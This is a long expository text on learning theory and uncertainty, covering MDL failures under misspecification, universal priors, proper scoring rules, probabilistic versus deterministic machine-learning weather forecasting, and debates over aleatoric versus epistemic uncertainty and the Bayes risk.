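One version of the minimum description length (MDL) principle is to choose the rule that gives the shortest message, counting both the rule and its exceptions. Grünwald and Langford showed in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* that a learner that does this can pick a bad rule no matter how much data it has.

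One version of their construction resembles the three-condition example. Half of all cases are easy, and every rule in the class gets them right. On the hard half, one good rule errs 30% of the time, while each of infinitely many other rules is right or wrong at random with equal probability. The good rule therefore errs in 15% of all cases, and each of the others in 25%.

A sample of 1,000 cases contains about 500 hard ones. Among slightly more than 2⁵⁰⁰ rivals, at least one almost certainly predicts all the hard cases correctly. Naming that rival takes about 500 bits, and it has no exceptions to list. Naming the good rule takes only a few bits, but listing its exceptions takes 610. The shortest message therefore uses a rival. A larger sample does not change this, because both message lengths grow in proportion to the sample size.

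The mistake comes from counting the bits for the good rule's errors as if those errors could occur on any example. Easy cases are recognisable because all the rules make the same prediction on them. A code with separate error rates for easy and hard cases would need only 441 bits for the good rule's exceptions, and a learner using it would choose the good rule over its rivals. The construction also needs a class with infinite VC dimension. Grünwald and Langford note that the problem does not arise when the VC dimension is finite or the noise is uniform.

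How bad can the chosen rule be? Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, found the exact worst case. If the best rule errs at rate e, the error rate of the chosen rule can approach

1 − 2^(−H(e)), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

For e = 15%, this is 34.5%. The remedy is to give more weight to the bits that name the rule than to the bits that list its exceptions. Zhu and Srebro proved that any fixed weight still leaves an excess error in the worst case, but a weight that grows like the square root of the sample size m removes it in the limit. With 1,000 cases the weight would be about 32, so the 500 bits that name the lucky rival would count as about 16,000.

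An agnostic learner arrives at a similar balance without any model of noise. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class satisfies

error on fresh cases ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)),

where L is the number of bits that name the rule. Grünwald and Langford call this the Occam's razor bound and show that choosing the rule with the lowest bound works for every distribution. With m = 1,000 and δ = 5%, a good rule with a 4-bit name gets a bound of 15% + 5.4% = 20.4%. The lucky rival gets 0% + 41.8%. The learner picks the good rule, although the bound tells it nothing about which of its predictions are doubtful.

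### Programs fed with random bits

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a theory of prediction that uses all computable hypotheses at once. It assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a string of 0s and 1s. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) compares the two usual ways of defining these probabilities.

Solomonoff's own definition uses deterministic programs. A universal computer, one that can imitate any other, receives the results of fair coin tosses as its input. The prior probability of a string x is the probability that the computer's output begins with x. A particular input of ℓ bits has probability 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs get more weight.

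The other definition, due to Leonid Levin, mixes probabilistic hypotheses. It takes every distribution νᵢ that a program can approximate from below, gives each a positive weight wᵢ, and adds them up:

ξ(x) = Σ wᵢ νᵢ(x).

Researchers already knew that the two definitions agree up to constant factors. Wood and colleagues proved that they give exactly the same class of priors (leaving aside the empty string), so any prior defined by a universal computer can also be defined by a permitted choice of weights, and vice versa.

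One direction is easy to see. The universal computer first reads a code that specifies which machine to simulate, then runs that machine on the remaining random bits. If the code for machine i has ℓᵢ bits, random input selects that machine with probability 2^(−ℓᵢ), which is its weight in Levin's mixture. The machine is deterministic, but random input gives its output a distribution, νᵢ. Every distribution in the mixture comes from some machine in this way.

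For example, a short program can use its random bits to print 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise for each label, as in the functional representation lemma. Suppose the string consists of the labels of 500 mixed cases, of which 150 are 1. The program prints this string with probability 0.3¹⁵⁰ × 0.7³⁵⁰, or about 2^(−441). The hypothesis that each label is independently 1 with probability 0.3 gives the string the same probability, so a program with random input and a biased coin are equivalent descriptions of the source.

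The equivalence depends on those random bits. Without them, a learner that looks for the shortest program that reproduces every noisy label has to build the noise into the program. Zhu and Srebro report an earlier result by Manoj and Srebro that bounds the error of such learners, again by 1 − 2^(−H(e)). If the best rule errs in 15% of cases, the bound allows an error rate of up to 34.5%, even with unlimited data.

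The theorem is also little help in choosing a practical method. No program can compute Solomonoff's prior exactly, and a real learner can search only a restricted class, in which a function and a distribution may have very different code lengths, as shown earlier. The theorem doesn't settle whether the random bits represent real chance or facts that nobody recorded.

The proof that Solomonoff's predictions converge to the truth requires only that the prior be at least some positive constant times each distribution in Levin's mixture. Wood and colleagues showed that more priors meet this condition than fit the two definitions. For instance, Solomonoff's prior always assigns some probability to the output stopping after the current string, while some of the additional priors assign none at the first step. Wood and colleagues leave open whether the extra properties of Solomonoff's prior make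 it a better predictor.

### An answer or a probability

Kearns and Schapire distinguish two goals for a learner. One is a good decision rule, which has a risk within ε of the Bayes risk. The other is a good model of probability, which is a function h(x) that is within γ of the true probability p(x), except on at most a fraction ε of cases.

A good model of probability always yields a good decision rule. To get one, answer 1 where h(x) is at least one half and 0 elsewhere. The proof compares this rule with the Bayes predictor in three kinds of case:

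1. Where h(x) is within γ of p(x), and p(x) is more than γ away from one half, both numbers lie on the same side of one half. The two rules agree, and nothing is lost.
2. Where p(x) is within γ of one half, the rules may disagree. The loss from a wrong choice is |2p(x) − 1|, which is at most 2γ.
3. On the remaining cases, at most a fraction ε, h(x) may be far off, but the loss is at most 1.

The excess risk over the Bayes predictor is therefore at most ε + 2γ. For example, if h is within 2 percentage points of p on 99% of cases, the decision rule's error rate is at most 5 percentage points higher than the Bayes predictor's.

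A good decision rule can be a poor model of probability. In the three-condition example, "a and b" is the best decision rule, but as a model of probability it is off by 0.3 on half of all cases. This is why Kearns and Schapire call the decision rule the easier goal.

The easier goal is enough only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Suppose label 1 means that a machine is about to fail, a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 4. If the probability of failure is p, acting has an expected cost of 1 − p and doing nothing has an expected cost of 4p, so acting costs less when p exceeds 0.2. On a mixed record p is 0.3, so acting is the better choice even though failure is less likely than not. Acting only when both a and b hold costs an average of 4 × 0.15 = 0.60 per case, compared with 0.35 for acting whenever a or b holds.

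A learner can also find "a or b" without estimating any probabilities, by counting each miss four times during training. That works if the relative weight of a miss and a false alarm is known and stays the same. If a miss later counts only twice as much as a false alarm, the threshold rises to one third and "a and b" is best again. Someone with the probabilities can switch rules at once, and two people who weigh the errors differently can use the same forecast.

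### Scoring a forecast that is never simply right or wrong

We can observe whether the machine failed, but not the 30% probability of failure. A scoring rule compares the stated probability with the observed outcome. It is proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other stated probability gives a worse one.

Not every natural score is proper. The table shows the expected loss of three forecasts on a mixed record where the true probability is 30%.

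| Forecast | Absolute error | Squared error | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 | unlimited |
| 30% | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

Under absolute error, a forecaster does best by stating 0%, which hides the risk. Squared error and code length are both strictly proper. They differ mainly in how heavily they penalize unwarranted certainty. Squared error never exceeds 1, but code length is infinite if the forecast was 0% and the event happens.

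For numbers such as temperatures, forecasters often use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution and y is the outcome, then

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|.

The first term is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome. *Learning calibrated probabilistic forecasts using Koopman mode decomposition* (2026) explains that the second term rewards spread, so an overconfident forecast gets little credit from it. For a forecast with no spread, the CRPS is the absolute error. For a yes-or-no event, it is the squared error of the stated probability, so the second term makes an otherwise improper score proper.

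Calibration is a different requirement. A forecaster is calibrated if the event happens in 30% of the cases given a 30% probability, and likewise for every other stated probability. This is desirable but easy to achieve without knowing much. In the three-condition example, 40% of all labels are 1, so a forecaster who says 40% every time is perfectly calibrated.

| Forecast | Calibrated? | Squared error | Average cost when a miss costs 4 and a false alarm 1 |
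|---|---|---|---|
| Always 40% | yes | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 65% if a holds, otherwise 15% | yes | 0.1775 | 0.475 |
| 0%, 30% or 100%, from a and b | yes | 0.105 | 0.35 |
| 100% if a and b both hold, otherwise 0% | no | 0.15 | 0.60 |

The first three forecasts are equally well calibrated but increasingly informative, so their squared error and cost fall. *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts* (2026) describes the aim of probabilistic forecasting as predictions that are both well calibrated and sharp (concentrated on a narrow range of outcomes).

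The last row shows why sharpness alone is not enough. This forecast uses both features and has a lower squared error than the one based on a alone, but when the forecast is 0%, the event happens in 20% of cases. Anyone who trusts that 0% will not act on the mixed records, and will lose more from their decisions than someone who uses the less informed but calibrated forecast.

### The evidence from weather forecasting

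Weather forecasting is a good test because researchers have built both kinds of model from the same data. Small errors in measuring today's weather grow quickly, so forecasters who use physics-based models have long run a model many times from slightly different starting points, which produces an ensemble of possible forecasts. ECMWF's *TIGGE at 20* (2026) marks two decades of a shared archive of such ensembles from weather centres around the world. (ECMWF is the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.)

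The first successful machine-learning weather models instead produced a single forecast, usually by minimising squared error. The best prediction under squared error is the average of the possible outcomes, which may not resemble any of them. If a storm will pass either north or south of a city, the average is a weak storm spread over both paths. If the wind will blow at 20 metres per second from either the east or the west, with equal chances, the average wind is zero. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *GenCast*, found both problems in GraphCast, a leading model of this type from Google DeepMind. Its forecasts lost fine detail, more so at longer range, and strongly underestimated wind speeds.

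GenCast, also from Google DeepMind, learns a distribution instead. Given the two most recent states of the atmosphere, it starts from random noise and refines it step by step into one possible state 12 hours later. Repeating this 30 times gives a sharp 15-day forecast. Different noise gives a different forecast, and blurring appears only when the forecasts are averaged.

Price and colleagues compared GenCast with an ensemble made from GraphCast by varying its starting conditions. They scored both with the CRPS on 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast range, and GenCast was better on 99.6% of them. GenCast also beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, ENS, on 97.4%, while the GraphCast ensemble beat ENS on only 27%. The GraphCast ensemble was consistently overconfident, so the real weather too often fell outside its range. When a function has learned to output averages, varying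 its input produces similar averages rather than a set of possible weather states.

GenCast and GraphCast differ in more than their training goal, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of learning a distribution. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (Adamov, Fuhrer and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer comparison. ECMWF's machine-learning model, AIFS, has one version trained to produce a single forecast and another of largely similar design, AIFS-ENS, trained to produce an ensemble. Adamov and colleagues turned the single-forecast version, GraphCast and two other models into ensembles by making small random changes to their weights, without retraining them. The table shows how much each ensemble improves on a forecast based on the historical climate, where 0 means no improvement and 1 means a perfect forecast.

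| Ensemble | Skill at 5 days | Skill at 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| AIFS-ENS, trained to produce a distribution | 0.580 | 0.256 |
| AIFS, weights randomly changed | 0.542 | 0.221 |
| GraphCast, weights randomly changed | 0.489 | 0.167 |
| ECMWF's physics-based ensemble | 0.518 | 0.207 |

Training for a distribution gave the best result, but the altered AIFS kept 86% of that skill at 10 days and beat the physics-based ensemble. That last comparison is rougher because the archive has gaps in the physics-based forecasts. A good function can evidently contain much of what a probabilistic forecast needs. However, finding the right changes took a separate search for each model, and the altered AIFS was well calibrated only at individual locations, where its spread at 10 days was close to its typical error. For the global average, its spread was 2.5 times the error. Each member uses the same altered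 weights throughout, which pushes its whole forecast in one direction.

The computing needed for training used to be a good reason to prefer a single forecast. Training GenCast took the equivalent of 160 days on one specialised chip. *Sonny-ENS* (Cheon, 2026) reduced this to 2.7 days on one older graphics processor. Sonny-ENS first learns to make a single forecast. A shorter second stage trains it with the CRPS while randomly switching off parts of the network, so that each run gives a different forecast. For the weather of 2022, its average CRPS was 8.3% lower than that of ENS, and it was better on 96% of 570 combinations of variable and forecast range. It also beat the operational version of GenCast on 69% of them. FGN, a newer Google DeepMind model, had a CRPS 6.3% lower than that of Sonny-ENS, but took 490 chip-days to train.

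The heatwave of July 2022, when temperatures in England first passed 40 °C, shows what the distribution adds. Five days ahead, the Sonny-ENS forecasts for England and northern France averaged 7.7 degrees above normal. The actual figure was 9.35, but individual forecasts ranged from 4.1 to 12.1, so anyone deciding whether to open cooling centres could see that a more extreme outcome than the average was possible. According to Price and colleagues, it is worth preparing whenever the probability of the event exceeds the cost of preparing divided by the loss it would prevent. If preparing costs a twentieth of the loss, any probability above 5% is enough.

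The average of a distribution can also be a good single forecast. From the fourth day onward, the Sonny-ENS ensemble average was more accurate than GraphCast on the upper-air variables Cheon compared.

Both deterministic and probabilistic weather models are now in regular use. ECMWF began running the single-forecast AIFS operationally in February 2025 and added the probabilistic AIFS-ENS that July. Google DeepMind publishes its GenCast forecasts, according to *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025). Adamov and colleagues note that many deployed machine-learning models still give only one forecast. The newer probabilistic models still learn functions. *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (2026) describes a widely used design in which a deterministic network receives random numbers as an extra input, and training with a score like the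 CRPS makes its outputs spread out by the right amount.

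## Is any noise irreducible in itself, or only relative to what is measured?

A weather model that takes random numbers as an extra input can forecast equally well whether the atmosphere is truly random or only too complicated to measure. In the three-condition example, the error rate of 15% falls to zero once someone records c. It is less clear whether every error rate would fall to zero with enough measurement, or whether some error would remain for any observer. Researchers call uncertainty aleatoric (from the Latin for a dice game) when they attribute it to chance in the process, and epistemic (from the Greek for knowledge) when they attribute it to a lack of knowledge. They disagree about whether this is a difference in the world or only in how people describe it.

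### Probability as a measure of ignorance

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every particle. Nothing would be uncertain to it, so Laplace took probability to reflect the limits of human knowledge. The physicist Edwin Jaynes later coined the term "mind projection fallacy" for the mistake of treating one's own uncertainty as a property of the thing itself. On this view, a spinning coin has a mass and a velocity, but the probability of one half that it lands heads describes what somebody knows about the coin.

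But people can apparently discover from data that the label is 1 in 30% of mixed cases, which makes the figure look like a fact about the world. A theorem by Bruno de Finetti suggests another explanation. Suppose someone considers a sequence of 0s and 1s exchangeable, meaning that reordering it doesn't change how probable they find it. If the sequence could go on forever, their beliefs about the outcomes match those of someone who thinks a coin with a fixed but unknown bias produces them. They can therefore learn about "the bias" without believing that it exists. *It's all in your head* (2026) uses the theorem to argue that probabilities always express rational degrees of belief, even when the cause of the uncertainty is random.

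The theorem does not establish when a sequence should be treated as exchangeable. If c is the same for all cases within a season, for example, the order of the labels carries information, and someone who ignores the order will predict badly.

### Objective chance and Bell's theorem

The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1980 that some probabilities, which he called chances, exist outside anyone's mind. He connected them to belief through a rule called the Principal Principle. Under this rule, someone who knows that an event has a 30% chance, and has no other information about the outcome, should be 30% confident that it will happen. Radioactive decay is the usual example of chance. Two atoms can be alike in every respect known to physics and still decay at different times. Lewis thought that in a deterministic world every chance would be either 0 or 1.

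Physicists could try to explain such differences by a hidden variable. In 1964 John Bell showed that an experiment can test a large family of these explanations. In one version, a source sends out pairs of photons in opposite directions, each towards a polariser that an experimenter sets at random to 0°, 60° or 120°. Each photon either passes through its polariser or does not. Quantum mechanics predicts that the two photons always give the same result when the angles are equal, but only 25% of the time when the angles differ.

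Suppose a hidden variable fixes the results in advance. Since the photons always agree at equal angles, both must carry the same list of three results, one for each angle. Each result has only two possible values, so at least two of the three must be equal. The photons would then agree for at least one of the three pairs of different angles, and so in at least a third of the trials with different angles. Experiments agree with the quantum prediction and rule out such lists. This test is possible because a pair of photons reveals two entries of the list. Each case in an ordinary learning problem reveals only one, so hidden lists can't be tested there.

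Bell's argument assumes that the setting of one polariser does not affect the result at the other, that the settings are independent of the hidden list, and that each measurement has a single result. Deterministic interpretations of quantum mechanics give up one of these assumptions. In Bohmian mechanics, exact particle positions determine every result, but the setting of one polariser can affect the result at the other. In the many-worlds interpretation, both results occur, in different branches of the universe. In superdeterminism, the settings are not independent of the hidden list.

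Physicists therefore have no proof that chance exists. *Which distribution were you sampled from?* (Höltgen and Williamson, 2024) points to Bohmian mechanics for this reason. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) follows standard quantum mechanics, in which physical law makes the randomness of decay irreducible, however rich the model. But Bohmian mechanics also implies that, in ordinary conditions, no observer can know the exact positions well enough to predict better than the quantum probabilities do. The Bayes risk of predicting a particle's spin is therefore the same on both accounts, for every set of features that anyone could record.

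### From small differences to unpredictable labels

Most learning problems concern loans, diseases or storms rather than single particles, but quantum uncertainty can still matter if the process magnifies tiny differences, as chaotic processes do. The physicists Andreas Albrecht and Daniel Phillips argued in 2014 that all successful practical uses of probability originate in quantum fluctuations. One of their examples is a game of billiards.

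Suppose the balls have a radius R of 3 cm, weigh 160 g, and travel a distance L of 1 m between collisions, at 1 m per second. If a ball is off course by a small distance δ when it hits another, its direction afterwards is off by an angle of about δ/R. By the next collision it is off course by δL/R, which is 33 times as much as before. The prediction fails when the error is as large as the ball, which takes about

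ln(R/δ) / ln(L/R) collisions.

| Source of the first error | Size of δ | Collisions until the prediction fails |
|---|---|---|
| Position measured to a thousandth of a millimetre | 10⁻⁶ m | 3 |
| Gravity of an unrecorded bystander, 70 kg and 1 m away | 2 × 10⁻⁹ m | 5 |
| Position measured a million times more precisely than in the first row | 10⁻¹² m | 7 |
| Quantum uncertainty | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ m | 10 |

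The last δ is roughly √(ħt/m), where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, t is the time between collisions (one second) and m is the mass of the ball. Albrecht and Phillips arrived at about eight collisions. The estimate is rough, but it depends only logarithmically on δ, so even a tenfold change in δ shifts it by less than one collision.

The first three rows would be the same in a fully deterministic world. Measuring a million times more precisely extends the prediction by only four collisions, and an observer would soon have to record every person in the room. Even if the exact starting state determines which half of the table a ball is in after ten collisions, no record that a real observer could make would determine it.

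Some of what people call random can be measured. Höltgen and Williamson mention that Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon beat casinos at roulette with a handmade device, and cite the philosopher Michael Strevens for the view that the probabilities in gambling look objective because extra information rarely changes them. They also doubt that quantum chances help to interpret everyday probabilities. Even if minute differences in the surroundings put the quantum probability of heads above 50% in one toss and below it in the next, nobody could calculate it.

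### A distinction that depends on the model

Engineers who estimate the risk of structural failure have long used the two labels without settling these questions. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller thinks it could be reduced with more data or a better model, and aleatory (another word for aleatoric) if not. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) likewise treats the boundary as a decision about where to stop refining the model. According to Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, the boundary depends on the available experimental apparatus.

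*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) defines both kinds of uncertainty relative to a setting, which consists of the features, the possible labels, the hypothesis class and the joint distribution. In its example, two classes overlap when the records contain one feature and separate completely when a second is added. Adding the feature removes aleatoric uncertainty but tends to increase epistemic uncertainty, because the learner needs more data to fit a rule with more features.

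Haußmann and colleagues accept this for a die roll, which is random only relative to a model that ignores the details of the throw. But they object that "aleatoric" then covers both uncertainty that a chosen model cannot reduce and uncertainty that physical law makes irreducible. The same formulas apply to both, but the difference matters to someone deciding whether to look for another feature.

### Does a poor hypothesis class add noise?

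Even with the features fixed, researchers disagree about what counts as aleatoric uncertainty. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, describe two schools. One defines it as whatever error the best rule in the class would still make with unlimited data. The other counts only the error that no rule on the recorded features could avoid. If a, b and c are all recorded but the class contains only rules that require every condition on a list, the best rule in the class still errs in 15% of cases. All of that error is aleatoric under the first definition. None of it is under the second, whose supporters usually call it epistemic because a larger class would remove it.

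Hüllermeier and Waegeman, like Haußmann and colleagues, count a model class's poor fit as epistemic uncertainty. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) do too, but they show in *Position* that common methods count it as noise. These methods train a model to predict both the average label and the variance around it. If the true variance is 0.01 but the predicted average is off by 0.3, the learned variance is about 0.01 + 0.3² = 0.10. In their demonstration, the true curve wiggles rapidly in one region, where the labels contain almost no noise. Several separately trained neural networks all smoothed over the wiggles, so the estimated aleatoric uncertainty there was high. The estimated epistemic uncertainty was low because the networks' predictions were similar.

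In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) propose asking which resource would reduce the uncertainty: data, computation or a larger hypothesis class. They trained networks of different sizes on a problem with known probabilities. With 20,000 training cases, networks with only one or two hidden units were more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted. This excess would look like noise because more data does not remove it, but it vanished in larger networks. More data can also raise a model's uncertainty. Networks trained on few cases were overconfident, and they became less certain and more accurate as the sample grew.

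Others have abandoned the two-way split. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* finds that it cannot express all the quantities researchers care about. Alamri and colleagues report that Sale and others defended the split in 2026, attributing its apparent failures to particular mathematical frameworks. Reporting the Bayes risk, the approximation error and the estimation error separately would resolve much of the disagreement over model classes. The name matters mainly because, as Kirchhof and colleagues warn, people may stop trying to reduce an error labelled "irreducible".

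### Young's theorem

Kirchhof and colleagues also describe a dispute over the word "epistemic". Suppose a learner has ruled out every hypothesis except two, "always 1" and "always 0". Measures based on disagreement between plausible hypotheses put epistemic uncertainty at its maximum, while measures based on how many hypotheses remain plausible put it close to its minimum. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, shows that the disagreement measure also conflicts with the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part of uncertainty that disappears with more training data.

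The proof uses a problem with two regions, home and remote. A single fair coin toss sets a hidden bit J for all cases. In the home region, every label is a fresh coin toss, independent of J. In the remote region, every label equals J. All the training data come from the home region, and the learner has to predict a label in the remote one.

The standard measure splits the uncertainty about that label into two parts:

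total uncertainty = uncertainty left if J were known + bits that knowing J would save.

The total uncertainty is one bit, because the learner has no reason to prefer either label. Anyone who knew J would know the label, so the aleatoric part is zero and the epistemic part is one bit. A single label from the remote region would remove this uncertainty completely, but a million more cases from the home region would not reduce it, because they contain no information about J.

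All of this uncertainty is therefore epistemic under the measure, but it would have to be aleatoric under the definition, because more training data never reduces it. Young concludes that no classification can satisfy both, and that whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on both the uncertainty and how data are gathered. This gives three categories: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data can remove, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from a different source can remove.

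The result also holds when the labels are noisy. If remote labels differ from J 10% of the time, 0.47 bits of the uncertainty are aleatoric and 0.53 are epistemic. One remote observation lowers the epistemic part to 0.21 bits on average, and five lower it to about 0.02, but home data leave it unchanged at 0.53.

Young also tested a popular estimate of epistemic uncertainty, the disagreement among separately trained networks. Eight networks learned to predict remote labels across many simulated problems, with J equal to 0 in some and 1 in others. The best forecast from home data is 50%, and all eight converged on it during training. Their disagreement fell to less than a thousandth of the true epistemic uncertainty. Calibration tests would not have revealed this underestimate, because a forecast of 50% is correct on average over both values of J.

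In another setting, linear models had more features than training cases, so the data left some combinations of weights undetermined. Each model kept its random starting values for those combinations. The models' disagreement therefore depended on the size of the starting values, and matched the true epistemic uncertainty only when the experimenter happened to choose the right size.

### How far the theorem reaches

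The theorem holds only if the training data contain no remote cases. If a share η of the training cases is remote, the expected epistemic uncertainty in the noiseless version is (1 − η)ⁿ bits after n cases, which is the probability that none of them is remote. With η = 0.1%, this is 0.90 bits after 100 cases and 0.37 after 1,000, but only 0.00005 after 10,000. More of the same data therefore reduces the uncertainty whenever the regions overlap at all, but it has almost no effect until n is comparable to 1/η, as Young's bounds for the noisy version confirm.

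The construction also excludes any link between the regions. Learners normally assume a link, for example that p(x) changes smoothly or never falls as x rises, so home data give some information about nearby remote cases. The conclusion applies where such an assumption would be unjustified. A bank that has always refused applicants below a certain credit score has no repayment records for them. More data on accepted applicants might support a guess just below the cut-off, but not far below it. A few hundred trial loans to the refused group would be enough to estimate its repayment rates. One loan would not, because real repayment is noisy and depends on more than one bit.

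Young anticipates the objection that few researchers take the definition literally, and that most would say only that some kind of data could reduce epistemic uncertainty. Young replies that this already makes reducibility depend on how data is gathered, and that many working systems rely on the literal version. For example, some respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data from the usual source. The criticism does not apply to a system that can request a label for the case it is uncertain about, because in the two-region problem that request would immediately reveal J.

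More surprisingly, home data can increase the epistemic term. In Young's simplest example, J and the label are independent fair bits, and a sensor shows whether they differ. Before the reading, knowing J would not help to predict the label, so the uncertainty is entirely aleatoric. After the reading, J determines the label, so the uncertainty is entirely epistemic. The total is one bit both times. On average, data never increase an ideal forecaster's total uncertainty, so a rise in the epistemic term reflects a shift from aleatoric to epistemic uncertainty rather than a worse forecast.

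The aleatoric category is relative in this scheme too. It contains the uncertainty that would remain if J were known, and the modeller decides what J includes. In the three-condition example, if J is only the long-run frequency of c, the uncertainty that remains about a mixed record once that frequency is known is aleatoric. If J also includes the value of c for that record, the same uncertainty is epistemic, and recording c removes it.

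### Does one person have a true risk?

Suppose label 1 in the three-condition example means that a borrower defaults, and that condition a holds for one borrower but b and c do not. Forecasters with different information would assign this borrower different risks of default.

| What the forecaster knows | Risk of default |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% |
| a holds | 65% |
| a holds and c does not | 50% |
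| a holds and b does not | 30% |
| a holds, b and c do not | 0% |

Every figure is the correct frequency for a group to which the borrower belongs. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such groups the reference class problem. Choosing the narrowest group doesn't solve it, because, as Höltgen and Williamson point out, with enough attributes that group contains only the borrower. Its frequency is then 0 or 1, and nobody knows which until the outcome occurs.

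In 2017, the statistician Philip Dawid surveyed attempts to define individual risk. Some try to derive individual probabilities from group frequencies, while others take individual probabilities as basic and build the frequencies from them. Dawid found the concept elusive on both approaches. A result he proved in 1985 explains part of the concept's appeal. Roughly, if two computable forecasting methods for the same sequence of events both stay calibrated on every subsequence that a computable rule can pick out in advance, their forecasts must eventually agree. This makes probabilities objective relative to a body of information, but it does not establish which body of information is the right one for a person.

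Models can disagree widely even when they share the same features, model class and loss. Höltgen and Williamson cite work by Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2023) on credit default, rearrest and medical diagnosis, in which models with almost equally good average scores often differed by 20 to 40 percentage points in the risk they gave to one person. A borrower who is told their risk is 30% might have been told 60% if the lender had used another model with a nearly equal average score. Too little data would have the same effect, so this disagreement does not prove that P(y|x) is undefined.

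### Should one assume a distribution at all?

Höltgen and Williamson go further and argue that, at least in social settings, researchers should not assume that a true distribution generated the data. They raise two difficulties with the natural defence, which is to read P(y|x) as a frequency in an actual population, such as everyone who applies for a loan in one country over 20 years. The frequency may change a good deal if the period is 10 years instead, especially when few people share a record. It may also be a poor guide. If only three people in the population have a certain very favourable record, and two of them happened to default, P(y|x) is two thirds, but a bank would be foolish to refuse the next applicant with that record on these grounds. The bank wants to learn the general pattern that links income to repayment.

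They propose to describe learning as drawing a training set from a finite population without replacement. Their theorem, adapted from Vladimir Vapnik, counts the possible draws for which the error rate of some rule in the class differs by more than ε between the l training cases and the k remaining ones. If k is at least l and l exceeds 2/ε, the share of such draws is below

9 · (2l)ᵈ/d! · exp(−ε²l/4),

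where d is the VC dimension. For threshold rules (d = 1), 10,000 training cases and ε = 10 percentage points, this is less than three draws in a million.

The theorem is stated without probabilities, but anyone who applies it must assume that their training set is not one of the rare bad draws. This is close to the assumption of random sampling that it was meant to replace, and it is especially doubtful when the training cases lie in the past and the remaining cases in the future.

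The finite view makes the cost of a bad sample easier to see, however. Höltgen and Williamson cite a formula by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng, in which the difference between a rule's average error in a sample of l cases and in the whole population of N has the size

|correlation between being sampled and being mispredicted| × √((N − l)/l) × standard deviation of the errors.

Suppose a rule errs on 15% of a million people, so its errors have a standard deviation of 0.36, and 10,000 of those people are sampled. With random sampling, the correlation between a person being sampled and the rule erring on that person is typically about 0.001 in size, which puts the sample error rate off by 0.4 percentage points. If people with hard-to-predict outcomes are slightly less likely to be sampled, and the correlation is 0.01 in size, the sample error rate is off by 3.6 points.

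A defender of P(y|x) can reply that Höltgen and Williamson's examples challenge its usefulness, not its existence. Once someone fixes the population, the period and the features, the frequency of each label among people with a given record is a definite number, even if it is two out of three. This reply is correct, but it implies that if the records are so detailed that no two people share one, every frequency is 0 or 1, a target function exists, and the irreducible error (the Bayes risk) is zero. No learner could find that function, because it is a list of what happened to each person. Learning is then hard because the target is complex rather than because the labels are noisy, as in the problems with deterministic labels that Ben-David and Urner studied.

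Such records give a Bayes risk above zero only if one assumes that a smoother p(x) lies behind the individual outcomes. Höltgen and Williamson accept this as a useful idealisation where frequencies are stable, as with gambling devices, and do not want to abolish it elsewhere. With a and b as the only features, each record covers a quarter of borrowers, and a bank can check whether the default rate on mixed records stays near 30% from year to year. With a hundred features, most records occur once, and the bank can check the assumed p(x) only by pooling borrowers whose records differ.

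## How much of the error is irreducible in practice, and how can one tell?

When most records occur only once, a bank cannot estimate the Bayes risk by counting the labels for each record. It can still find an upper limit by testing a model, because every predictor's risk is at least the Bayes risk. If the model errs on 170 of 1,000 fresh cases, its risk is very probably below 20%, and so is the Bayes risk. This works for any distribution, as long as the test cases are a random sample from it.

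A lower limit on the irreducible error is much harder to find than an upper limit. A model's high error rate shows only that one rule is poor, and nobody can test every rule.

### Why a lower limit needs an assumption

Suppose a sample contains 1,000 cases, each with a different record, and the labels look like coin tosses. If a fresh coin toss decides each label, the Bayes risk is 50%. But if someone tossed a coin once in advance for every possible record and wrote the results in a table, the table is a target function and the Bayes risk is zero. As long as no record occurs twice, both processes produce the same kind of data. An estimator therefore can't distinguish them, and any estimate of the Bayes risk is at least 25 percentage points off for one of them. A larger sample does not help if there are so many possible records that none repeats.

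This argument lets the problem grow with the sample. For a single fixed problem, some estimators do approach the Bayes risk as the sample grows, but there is no guarantee of how fast. In *Lower bounds for Bayes error estimation*, Antos, Devroye and Györfi (1999) proved that for any estimator and any sequence of numbers that shrinks to zero, however slowly, there is a distribution for which the estimator's expected error is at least as large as the sequence at infinitely many sample sizes. This is true even if the only feature is a whole number.

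A lower limit on the Bayes risk therefore needs either an assumption about the distribution or a different kind of data.

### Repeated inputs and near neighbours

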